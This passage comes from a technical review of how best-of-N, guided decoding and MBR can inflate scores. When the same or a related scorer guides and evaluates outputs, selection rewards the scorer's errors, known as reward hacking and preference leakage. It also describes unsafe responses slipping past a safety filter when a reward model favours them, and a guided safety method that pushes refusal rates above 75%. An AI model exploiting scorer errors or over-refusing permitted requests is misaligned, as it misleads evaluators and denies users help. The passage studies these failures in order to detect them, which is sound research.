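Researchers can't work out c from how well the two scorers agree. In the original model with c = 0.5, P and E have a correlation of 0.75 on ordinary responses. Two more accurate scorers, with independent errors of variance 1/3, would have the same correlation but no inflation. Researchers need human ratings or some other measure of true quality to tell these cases apart.

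### When true quality falls

In this model, true quality keeps rising with N, but more and more slowly. The model therefore can't represent the worst outcome, in which stronger guidance raises the score but makes the responses worse.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines this outcome for any method with a setting, such as N, that raises both the average guidance score and the distance from the base model's usual outputs. Reward hacking occurs if the setting has a value above which average true quality is always lower than at that value. The largest such value is the hacking threshold.

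Their analysis replaces each guidance score with its percentile u among the model's ordinary responses to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of N responses is below u only if all N are, which has a probability of u^N. If Q(u) is the average true quality of responses at percentile u, the average quality of best-of-N is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

Suppose every response is either good or bad. The guidance scorer correctly ranks bad responses in the bottom half, but it also ranks bad responses in the top 5%. All the responses in between are good. The share of good responses under best-of-N is then 0.95^N − 0.5^N. The table also includes a scorer with the same ranking, except that the responses in its top 1% are good.

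| Share of good responses | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% all bad | 45% | 75% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| Top 5% bad except the top 1% | 46% | 79% | 59% | 51% | 92% |

The paper's main theorem applies when true quality is bounded and a higher setting always shifts probability towards higher percentiles, as a larger N does. Average true quality then either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, depending on the slope of Q at the lowest and highest guidance scores. If Q slopes upwards at both ends, quality keeps rising as the setting increases, and if it slopes downwards at both, quality keeps falling. If Q slopes upwards at the lowest scores and downwards at the highest, quality rises and then falls. If the slopes are reversed, quality falls and then rises.

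The theorem is too strong as stated. In the last row of the table, true quality is bounded, but the share of good responses rises, falls and rises again. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more careful version, in which V(N) can't have more turns than Q. So if Q has a single peak, V(N) has at most one. That peak can be at N = 1, in which case any selection makes the responses worse.

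HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, estimates the best setting from a set of responses with both guidance scores and true scores. It converts the guidance scores to percentiles, calculates how average true quality changes with the setting, and finds the point where the change is zero. For best-of-N, it solves

∫ Q(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

and rounds N to a whole number. If Q has several turns, this point could be a low point or a minor peak, so it is safer to plot the whole curve.

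HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which chooses among the N candidates at random but favors higher-scoring ones. In one test, the guidance scorer was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Tuned soft best-of-N beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% in true reward once N reached about 50.

HedgeTune needs true scores, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting from an LLM judge or a more powerful reward model that would be impractical to run on every response. This is workable, but a judge used to set N is part of the guidance and is no longer a held-out scorer.

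### The top of the score range

Half of the responses chosen by best-of-16 come from the top 4% of guidance scores. For best-of-64, half come from roughly the top 1%. Pairwise accuracy averages over all responses, so it can hide errors among the highest-scoring ones.

Gui and colleagues show that when N is large, the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. Their results assume that true quality has a maximum and a minimum.

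| Errors in the guidance score | Average true quality as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace (large errors are more common) | Levels off above the average for ordinary responses |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t (very large errors are much more common) | Eventually returns to the average for ordinary responses |
| Normal, but larger for bad responses | Can end below the average for ordinary responses |

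The first three rows also assume that errors are independent of quality. With normal errors, a very large error is so unlikely that an extreme score is good evidence of quality. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, which is about as likely for a bad response as for a good one. If bad responses have larger errors, they eventually get most of the top scores. This happened in one simulation even though the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

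A curve that is still rising at N = 64 could still fall at larger N. In the simulations, quality fell within N = 512 when the errors had the heaviest tails. With a milder heavy-tailed distribution, quality rose steadily over that range, although the theory predicts an eventual fall in that case too.

Gui and colleagues check a real scorer by calculating its tail excess, the average true quality of the top-scoring responses minus the average for all responses. A negative value means the top-scoring responses are worse on average than randomly chosen ones. The calculation uses only the ranking of the scores, so a reward model's arbitrary scale doesn't affect the result.

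They applied it to 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. The tail excess for the top eighth of scores was negative in only 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all on programming problems. Accuracy with one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, was highest at N = 2 and 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. Selecting with three others lowered accuracy from the start, even with a model as large as Nemotron-340B, where the loss was 7.6 points by N = 32.

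Gui and colleagues then used half of the prompts to choose a limit on N and the other half to test it. In the six combinations with a negative tail excess, the limit improved accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32. The tail excess predicted where a limit would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it almost as well. These results suggest that true quality seldom falls at moderate N when answers can be marked right or wrong. They are weaker evidence about helpfulness or style, where a scorer can favour length or a confident tone and there is no fact to check its preference against.

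The formula for V(N) also gives the evaluation scorer's bias in a best-of-N evaluation if Q(u) is replaced by the average amount by which that scorer overrates responses at guidance percentile u. Human ratings of the responses that the guidance scorer rates highest are therefore much more informative about this bias than human ratings of random responses.

### Unsafe responses that pass a filter

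Some systems sample several responses, discard those that a safety filter flags, and choose the remaining response with the highest reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse what happens when the filter wrongly passes some unsafe responses. The danger depends on how many unsafe responses the filter passes and how highly the reward model ranks them.

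Suppose 1% of a model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe response. Best-of-N returns one of them with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 15% for N = 16, 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. But if the unsafe responses scored lower than the safe ones, a larger N would make the system safer.

Both directions appeared in an experiment that sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, and the HarmBench classifier decided which of the remaining ones were unsafe. When the Beaver reward model ranked the responses, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%. The responses and the filter's decisions were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the ranking.

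Wachi and colleagues also distinguished two ways that selection can produce an unsafe response. At N = 256, the filter left no safe response to choose from in 1.6% of cases with either reward model. An unsafe response outscored the safe ones in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

Without human labels, it is hard to say how many of these responses were really unsafe. The HarmBench classifier flagged 22% of safe responses in tests by Eiras and colleagues, so some of the apparent failures may be false alarms. False alarms could also account for part of the rise if Beaver favours the kind of safe response that the classifier wrongly flags.

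The filter can't measure this system's safety. The system returns only responses that the filter has passed, so the unsafe share by the filter's labels is always zero. Choosing at random among the responses that pass is a useful control because it shows the filter's effect without the reward model.

### How far best-of-N can move the outputs

The standard measure of how far guidance moves a model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-N, it is the average, over the responses the method returns, of

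log(probability under best-of-N / probability under ordinary sampling)

At percentile u, the ratio inside the logarithm is N u^(N−1). The average of log u for the chosen responses is −1/N, so the divergence is

log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, this is 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers had treated it as exact. If a model has only two possible responses, equally likely, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is close to exact when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the N samples. This is usually true of long answers but may not be true of short, standard refusals.

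The way best-of-N works also limits how much it can change the responses:

- No response, and no type of response, can become more than N times as likely. A type that makes up 0.1% of ordinary responses can't exceed 1.6% under best-of-16.
- Best-of-16 can change the share of any type of response by at most 78 percentage points, according to a bound from Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. For example, if 17% of ordinary responses contain a bulleted list and the guidance scorer ranks them above all the others, 95% of the chosen responses will have one.
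- If a score is normally distributed across ordinary responses, its average can't rise by more than √(2 × 1.84) = 1.92 standard deviations. The actual rise in the guidance score is 1.77. For N = 256, the limit is 3.02, so sixteen times as many samples raise it by little more than half.
- The guidance scorer can't prefer best-of-16 to an ordinary response more than 16/17 = 94% of the time, as Beirami and colleagues show. Even a scorer that assigned random numbers would reach this limit.

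These bounds don't show how much of a gain in the score is real. Mroueh extends them to true reward and finds that the possible gain shrinks when the guidance scorer overestimates quality.

Also, the limits apply to how far best-of-N diverges from ordinary sampling, not from greedy decoding. Greedy decoding gives every response except one a probability of zero, so the divergence from it is infinite whenever best-of-N can return anything else. A small divergence from ordinary sampling therefore doesn't mean that the guided text will resemble the greedy text.

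### Scores for unfinished text

Token-level guidance doesn't have the same limits. In the earlier example about freezing rice, "Great" had a probability of 0.10 as the opening word. Best-of-16 would open with it at most 81% of the time, even if the reward model always gave the highest scores to responses that began with it. With w = 3, token-level guidance opens with it every time. For a word with a probability of 0.01, the limit for best-of-16 is 15%, but token-level guidance could still choose it every time if w were large enough and the word were among the k candidates.

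The decoder also has to choose each token before the response is complete. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a property called score consistency that would address this. If one complete response scores at least as high as another, each of its openings must also score at least as high as the other's opening of the same length. With such a scorer, a token-by-token search would reach the highest-scoring response.

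No useful scorer can fully meet the condition of score consistency. Suppose the best answer about rice is "Yes, for up to three months", a mediocre one is "That depends on your freezer", and a bad one is "Yes, for up to three years". The best and worst answers have the same first five words. Score consistency would require the mediocre answer's opening to score no higher than the best answer's and no lower than the worst's, so all three openings would need exactly the same score. A more realistic aim is to predict how good the finished response will be on average.

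Xie and colleagues tested how far ordinary reward models are from this ideal, using pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. The response that people had preferred got the higher score in 57% of pairs after five tokens and in 60% after 50 tokens. Random guessing would reach 50%, and the reward model in ARGS reached only about 75% on finished responses. Early scores are therefore only slightly informative, partly because five tokens often don't show which answer will be better.

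Shared errors are also harder to analyse in guided decoding than in best-of-N. The scores used for guidance are of fragments rather than the finished responses that are evaluated, so c can be below 1 even if the same reward model is used for both. That should reduce the inflation, but guided decoding makes 128 choices in a 128-token response, where best-of-N makes one, and each choice can select another error.

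Xie and colleagues tried to improve the early scores by training reward models on pairs of responses cut off at random points. They removed pairs where a reference reward model's scores contradicted the original preference, and gave more weight to pairs where those scores clearly differed. They tested the result on school mathematics problems with two small Llama models, and used GPT-4 to check the answers.

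| Method | Accuracy, 1B model | Accuracy, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| ARGS with an ordinary reward model | 45.5% | 55.0% |
| ARGS with the new reward model | 52.5% | 61.0% |
| Best-of-16 with an ordinary reward model | 63.5% | 70.5% |

All the accuracies are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests there were only 200 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little. The drop in accuracy with ordinary ARGS is larger and appears with both models, while best-of-16 improved accuracy. ARGS also lowered the average reward, from −2.45 to −3.82 for the smaller model, so checking the reward on finished responses would have revealed this failure. On HH-RLHF conversations, however, ARGS slightly raised the average reward with both Llama models that Xie and colleagues tested.

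## Experiments that bring in a second scorer

An evaluation scorer overrates guided text more when it shares more errors with the guidance scorer. Researchers can get some evidence of this by guiding with one scorer, evaluating with another, and repeating the comparison at several guidance strengths. If stronger guidance keeps improving the responses, both scores should rise. If it mostly produces more text that the guidance scorer overrates, the guidance score will keep rising while the evaluation score levels off or falls.

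Scorers use different scales, so the gains need a common unit, such as the standard deviation of each score across ordinary responses. Even in a common unit, the held-out gain will usually be smaller, because selection also rewards errors in the guidance scorer that the held-out scorer doesn't share. In the simple model of shared errors, the held-out gain is (1 + c)/2 of the guidance gain at every N. A ratio that stays constant as N grows is therefore normal, but a falling ratio is a warning. The held-out gains in this table are invented.

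| N | Guidance gain | Held-out gain, steady case | Ratio | Held-out gain, falling case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

In the falling case, the two scorers increasingly disagree about heavily guided text, so at least one of them must be wrong about it, though not necessarily the guidance scorer. The steady case doesn't rule out error either, because the model predicts it when c = 0.5, and a third of the held-out gain is error at that value.

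### Gold reward models and shared pretraining

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic version of this experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every guidance strength would have cost too much, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called it the gold reward model. They used its labels on pairs of responses to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then guided best-of-N with the smaller models and scored the chosen responses with the gold one.

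The smaller model's score kept rising with N, while the gold score rose, levelled off and could then fall. A simple formula fitted the gold curves:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from ordinary sampling, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how soon the curve bends down. The peak is at d = α / (2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-N reaches at about N = 148. The score doesn't return to its starting value until N is about 24 million. At N = 16, it has made 90% of its possible gain, so a study that stopped there would cover only the rising part of the curve.

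Larger reward models and more training pairs led to higher peaks. Later work supports this general picture but shows that a fall isn't inevitable. Gui and colleagues found that top-scoring responses were seldom worse than average on tasks with checkable answers. The gold experiment also couldn't detect bad habits that the smaller models learned from the gold model. The gold model defined quality, so those habits counted as improvements.

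In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied where shared errors come from. They pretrained T5, Google's language model, several times with different random seeds. To make reward models, they fine-tuned each copy several times on the same preference data, again with different seeds. The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs but often disagreed about responses that one of them had helped to select. Those with the same pretraining seed disagreed less, and combining reward models with different pretraining seeds protected better against overoptimisation.

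A second reward model fine-tuned from the same starting weights is therefore a weak check on the first. Separate pretraining helps but isn't enough. Reward models pretrained with different seeds still pushed responses towards lists when the goal was helpfulness, probably because they were all trained on the same preference data.

### Separate classifiers for style

Researchers working on style took a similar precaution early on. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2020) steered GPT-2 by using a classifier's gradients to adjust the model's internal activity at each token. To control sentiment, they trained the guiding classifier on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, and evaluated the results with a separate classifier trained on IMDB film reviews.

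The evaluation classifier assigned the requested sentiment to 52% of the unguided texts and 79% of the texts from the full method. The full method steered the text and used the guiding classifier to choose among several samples. Steering alone reached 64% and choosing alone 62%, so neither part accounted for the whole gain. The two classifiers were trained on different sets, which makes it less likely that they learned the same accidental patterns. But both learned sentiment from film reviews, so they might both score a text as positive because it reads like a favourable review.

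FUDGE, from Yang and Klein (2021), multiplies each candidate token's probability by a classifier's estimate of how likely the finished text is to have the desired attribute. In one experiment, it made English translations of informal Spanish conversations more formal. Yang and Klein trained the guiding classifier on the part of a formality dataset about entertainment and music, and the evaluation classifier on the part about family and relationships. The evaluation classifier's average formality score rose from 0.45 without guidance to 0.51 with it.

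Splitting the data by topic is a better test than splitting it at random. If the guiding classifier had learned that band names are a sign of informal writing, a classifier trained on a random half of the same data would probably learn this too, but one trained on family advice probably wouldn't. Splitting by topic doesn't remove errors that come from how the dataset's creators defined or collected formal writing, since both parts come from the same dataset.

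### An outside check on a safety method

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, steer a frozen language model with a separate safety module called SVGT. The module includes a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether the text is harmful. At regular intervals during generation, SVGT calculates which change would lower the discriminator's risk score and converts that change into a few artificial tokens that the language model attends to.

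The harmful score in the main results is the probability of harm estimated by the same discriminator that guides decoding. Chen and colleagues also report the attack success rate on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table gives both measures as percentages, without and with guidance.

| Language model | Harmful score, WildGuardMix | Harmful score, BeaverTails | Attack success, HarmBench |
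|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24.4 → 2.7 | 35.9 → 19.9 | 68.7 → 14.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 26.8 → 6.2 | 59.9 → 28.0 | 70.3 → 19.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.7 → 7.8 | 59.0 → 28.6 | 67.0 → 18.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8 → 6.6 | 50.9 → 13.4 | 77.2 → 17.2 |

According to the abstract, SVGT generally reduces harmful scores by over 70%. This holds for all four models on WildGuardMix, but only for Mistral-7B on BeaverTails, where the other three models' scores fell by 45 to 53%. Both datasets also supplied training data for the discriminator, so these scores measure how well the steering worked more than how safe the responses were.

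The paper's check with outside scorers is more informative. Three judges that had no part in the guidance rescored responses to 100 HarmBench items. The share of answers they rated harmful fell from 63% to 20%, from 67% to 21%, and from 65% to 20%, respectively. With 100 items, sampling error is eight or nine points on each figure, far less than the drops of 43 to 46 points. Errors in the discriminator alone seem unlikely to produce such a large change under all three judges.

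The close match between the judges is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all scored the same 100 items. If the sample happened to favor SVGT, it would have done so with every judge. The figures also compare only one guidance setting with no guidance, so they don't show whether the judges would start to disagree with the discriminator under stronger guidance.

The judges scored only harm, so their scores can't rule out over-refusal. On HarmBench, the refusal rate with SVGT rose to at least 75% for every model, and to 92% for Mistral-7B. Chen and colleagues generated text by sampling at a temperature of 0.7, so the results show an improvement over sampled text rather than over greedy decoding.

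### Separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness

*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on MARA, a method in which a small network accepts or rejects each token the language model proposes. The network has only about 4 million parameters, and its decisions are often close to random. The new method, TUSA, therefore lets the network intervene only when its confidence is fairly high and the token carries some meaning, so it does not intervene on about half the tokens.

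Two Beaver models score the responses in the evaluation, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. To compare results across judges, Zhu and colleagues use the share of prompts that TUSA wins minus the share it loses. This is a good choice because it depends only on which response each judge scores higher.

These are the Beaver results on 199 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, in percentage points. Positive numbers favour TUSA.

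| Language model | Helpfulness against no guidance | Harmlessness against no guidance | Helpfulness against MARA | Harmlessness against MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | −0.5 | 27.1 | 36.2 | −5.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 4.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.1 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Each figure has a sampling error of up to 14 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The largest ones suggest that TUSA made Mistral-7B-v0.1 safer than it was without guidance, and made Llama-3.2-3B more helpful.

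The abstract reports a gain of up to 15.6% in "safety preference" over MARA. That figure measures overall preference with Mistral-7B-v0.1 on these prompts, where TUSA scored much better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness. Across the three safety benchmarks and five language models, TUSA scored lower than MARA on harmlessness in 9 of 15 comparisons.

The overall preference hides this because of how the paper defines it. A response wins if it is better on both qualities, loses if it is worse on both, and ties otherwise. Zhu and colleagues present this as a strict rule that rewards only improvements on both. But let a be the share of prompts on which TUSA is better on both, b the share on which it is only more helpful, h the share on which it is only more harmless, and d the share on which it is worse on both. If neither scorer gives exact ties, then

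- net helpfulness = a + b − h − d
- net harmlessness = a + h − b − d
- overall preference = a − d

The overall preference is exactly the average of the helpfulness and safety preferences, so a large gain in helpfulness can outweigh a loss of safety. Even if several judges correctly agreed on an overall gain of about 15 points, the guided responses could still be less safe than MARA's.

The Beaver models also come from the same research group as PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, two of the paper's three safety benchmarks. The group trained the models on PKU-SafeRLHF preferences. Good scores on these benchmarks may partly reflect that group's definition of a safe answer.

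### Crossing two scorers

Evaluating scorer A's guidance with scorer B can't separate the effect of reusing a scorer from other differences between A and B. For example, B might be less sensitive to any improvement. Guiding with each scorer and evaluating each result with both solves this problem. This gives four combinations, two with the same scorer for guidance and evaluation and two with different scorers.

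Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, used a second scorer to evaluate MBR decoding in translation from English into Spanish, German and Russian. They generated up to 128 candidates per sentence with Qwen3-1.7B and selected translations using each of two learned metrics in turn, COMET-22 and a smaller version of xCOMET. They then scored the selected translations against human references with both metrics.

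The researchers wanted to predict which sentences would gain most from extra candidates. They measured the gain as the average score with 128 candidates minus the average with one. These are the Spearman correlations between four of their eight predictors and the gain.

| Predictor | COMET-22 guides and evaluates | COMET-22 guides, xCOMET evaluates | xCOMET guides, COMET-22 evaluates | xCOMET guides and evaluates |
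|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's uncertainty about each token | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Improbability of the greedy translation | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Length of the source sentence | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Predicted difficulty (SENTINEL-24) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.41 |

The model's uncertainty looks like a good predictor of the gain when COMET-22 is used both to choose outputs and to evaluate them, with a correlation of 0.49. The correlation falls to 0.27 when xCOMET evaluates COMET-22's choices, while the correlation for length rises from 0.15 to 0.33. Averaged over the two scorers, however, the correlation for length is 0.32 when the same scorer has both roles and 0.20 when the roles are split, so a study with only the first two combinations might wrongly conclude that reusing a scorer weakens it. For all eight predictors, the average correlation is higher when the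 same scorer has both roles.

These correlations suggest that conclusions about where guidance helps can depend on the choice of evaluation scorer. If a paper uses the same scorer for guidance and evaluation and reports that guidance helps most on prompts where the model is uncertain, part of that pattern may come from the scorer. The correlations don't measure how large the gains were or how much reusing the scorer inflated them.

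The same design would work for the gains themselves. Researchers could express each gain in standard deviations and subtract the average of the two split combinations from the average of the other two. This difference estimates how much reusing a scorer adds to the measured gain. It doesn't include errors that both scorers share, because those raise all four gains. COMET-22 and xCOMET may well share some errors, since their development teams overlap.

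### Preference leakage

Two scorers can also be related through a third model that produced the training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each of these large models answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, giving each large model a "student", and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. Finally, the large models judged the students' responses to two sets of questions, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

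GPT-4o's Mistral student beat Gemini's on 55.1% of AlpacaEval questions when GPT-4o was the judge, but on only 36.8% when Gemini was. The responses were the same, so changing the judge moved the win rate by 18.3 points and reversed the result. By comparison, Wu and colleagues reported that MBR gained 3.5 points over greedy decoding on AlpacaEval.

Li and colleagues summarise this in a preference leakage score. For each student, they calculate how far the win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average from the two judges, as a share of that average. They then average the two results:

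½ × [ (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05 ] = 18.4%

When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score is almost the same as the change in win rate from swapping the judges. These are the average scores for the two sets of questions.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
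| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with high scores include Gemini. The score can't show which judge in a pair is biased, but human annotations of 100 AlpacaEval questions also suggested that Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama favoured its own least. The effect is therefore large for some models and absent for others. Its size also depends on the judge's prompt. Rewording the prompt raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%.

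Further tests with Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini varied the relationship and the type of training.

| Relationship or training method | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% or 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family, but a different series, wrote them | 2.8% |
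| Judge chose between pairs of training answers | 5.2% |
| Judge's answers appeared only as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

The score barely falls when an extra model is between the judge and the student. (One figure is for the same training prompts and the other is for different ones.) It falls much more when the judge is a different model from the teacher's family. However, the judges from different series were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. If they made more random errors, that would also have moved the score closer to zero.

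The 5.2% figure for choosing between pairs is probably the most relevant to guided decoding, because many reward models are trained on a language model's choices in a similar way, while the model that writes the responses stays frozen. The comparison is loose, because strong guidance could select for the judge's preferences more heavily than one round of training does. A leakage experiment with a reward model as the guidance scorer would show whether it does.

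The bias is hard to detect by asking the judge. When Li and colleagues asked the large models to recognise their own students' responses, accuracy was between 30% and 53%, roughly chance. A small classifier could tell the three students' responses apart 82% of the time, so the texts did differ. Much of the difference seems to be in style. In a later test with Gemini 2.0, another model rewrote the responses to remove their distinctive style, and the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

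Li and colleagues also tried to correct the bias, using human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a student of GPT-4. As the judge, GPT-4 wrongly preferred the student's response 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other. Telling it to be impartial did not narrow the gap (18.3 points), and neither did paraphrasing (18.7). A correction estimated from similar held-out examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but using one correction for all cases increased it to 20.7.

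### Links to check between two scorers

Before treating an evaluation scorer as independent, researchers can check for four links with the guidance scorer.

| Link | Example | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Khanov and colleagues guided with one OPT reward model and evaluated with a larger one | Reward models with the same pretraining seed shared more errors |
| Preference data | Both of those OPT reward models learned from SHP | Reward models with separate pretraining still favoured lists |
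| Labelling model | One model labels the guidance scorer's training data and then judges the outputs | Leakage of 5.2% when the judge had chosen between training answers |
| Developer | COMET-22 and xCOMET | Leakage of 8.9% for judges from the same series as the teacher |

The labelling model is the easiest link to miss, because it may appear only in the description of a dataset. Wu and colleagues guided MBR decoding with Prometheus and evaluated with GPT-4o, but Prometheus was trained on feedback written by GPT-4, an earlier model from the same company as GPT-4o. The AISP results have a similar problem. Both guidance scorers, UltraRM and Eurus, learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings by GPT-4, and GPT-4 also judged the final comparison.

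Because of these links, a gain on both scorers is weak evidence of better responses, though the reported gains may still be real. If the two scorers give conflicting results on the guided text, the warning is especially strong, because their shared errors would have pushed the results towards agreement.

A scorer that shares no data, model or developer with the guidance scorer is a better check, but the two can still make the same errors. Different groups of raters may all prefer longer or more confident answers, and scorers trained on their choices can learn the same preference.

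## Human ratings of guided and greedy outputs

Two automatic scorers can give guided text similar scores and both be wrong. The most direct check is to have people rate the same outputs. Some of the best evidence comes from machine translation, where raters can check each output against a source text, and from work on reducing toxic language.

### Expert ratings of MBR translations

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) compared MBR with greedy decoding in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 128 translations of each source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and used one metric at a time to choose among them. Experts then marked the errors in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs.

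The MBR translations scored higher than the greedy ones on the metric used to select them and on related neural metrics, which are trained models, unlike BLEU and chrF. But the experts generally did not rate single-metric MBR above greedy decoding, and in some cases they rated it significantly worse. A researcher who guided decoding with one of these neural metrics and evaluated with another would therefore have reported an improvement that the experts did not find.

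The simple model of shared errors shows how this can happen. Gains in the model are measured against the average sampled output, but greedy output is often better than that average, as Song and colleagues found in most of their comparisons. Suppose the average sampled translation is 0.85 units worse than the greedy one, and choosing by one metric improves on that average by 0.8. The chosen translations are then 0.05 worse than greedy. A second metric whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first metric's would measure a gain of 1.2, so it would score the same translations 0.35 above greedy.

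Kovacs and colleagues also chose translations with an ensemble of metrics, which beat greedy decoding in the experts' ratings. In the same model, averaging four metrics cuts the variance of the guidance error from 1 to 0.625 and raises the true gain from 0.80 to 0.89, just enough to overtake greedy decoding. But if the ensemble includes every good metric, none is left for an independent evaluation.

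Each translation had only one rater, so the study can't show how often a second expert would have agreed. Random rating errors should mostly cancel out over 400 segments, but a rater's consistent preferences may not.

The result also conflicts with earlier work. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, cite four studies from 2022 and 2023 as evidence that people consistently prefer metric-guided translations to those from methods such as greedy decoding. Translation models were weaker then, so they may have made more serious errors for a metric to catch. If so, guidance will help less as models improve, and older human studies are poor evidence about newer models.

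### Metric interference

Pombal and colleagues use the name metric interference (MINT) for using the same or related metrics both to shape a system's outputs and to evaluate them. An ordinary evaluation metric M scores a translation h(x) of a source text x, often by comparing it with a reference translation r. Under interference, the translation itself depends on a metric M′:

score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

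M′ can be M itself or another metric with similar errors. Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among finished outputs, as in MBR and best-of-N, and indirect when it is used to change the model's weights, for example by selecting training data.

Pombal and colleagues measured direct interference using Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation. They generated 20 candidates for each text and chose among them with BLEU, chrF, or one of two neural metrics, COMET-22 and BLEURT. Some of the results for English into Chinese are shown below. Higher is better in every column.

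| Decoding | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 |
| MBR with BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 86.82 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.97 | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 |

Compared with greedy decoding, choosing outputs with COMET-22 raises the COMET-22 score by 1.16 points but lowers the BLEURT score by 0.34. Choosing with BLEURT raises the BLEURT score by 1.44 points but lowers the COMET-22 score by 0.16. A paper that reported only one metric could make either method look like a clear success or a slight failure.

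English into Chinese was the extreme case among the four language pairs that Pombal and colleagues tested. In the other three, the neural metrics agreed on whether MBR beat greedy decoding. That agreement is hard to interpret, since Kovacs and colleagues found the same kind of agreement where experts saw no improvement. The falls in BLEU and chrF don't establish which method was better either, because a good translation can use different words from the reference.

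Pombal and colleagues cite a conversion table in which a gain of more than one COMET point means that people would prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. They warn that the table probably overestimates the preference here. It assumes ordinary translations, and scores relate to quality differently for guided ones.

Scores from two LLM judges showed the same pattern in Chinese-to-English translation. One judge was Prometheus 2 7B, which Wu and colleagues used to guide chat responses. The other was InstructScore, which gives negative scores, where closer to zero is better.

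| Decoding | chrF | COMET-22 | Prometheus | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
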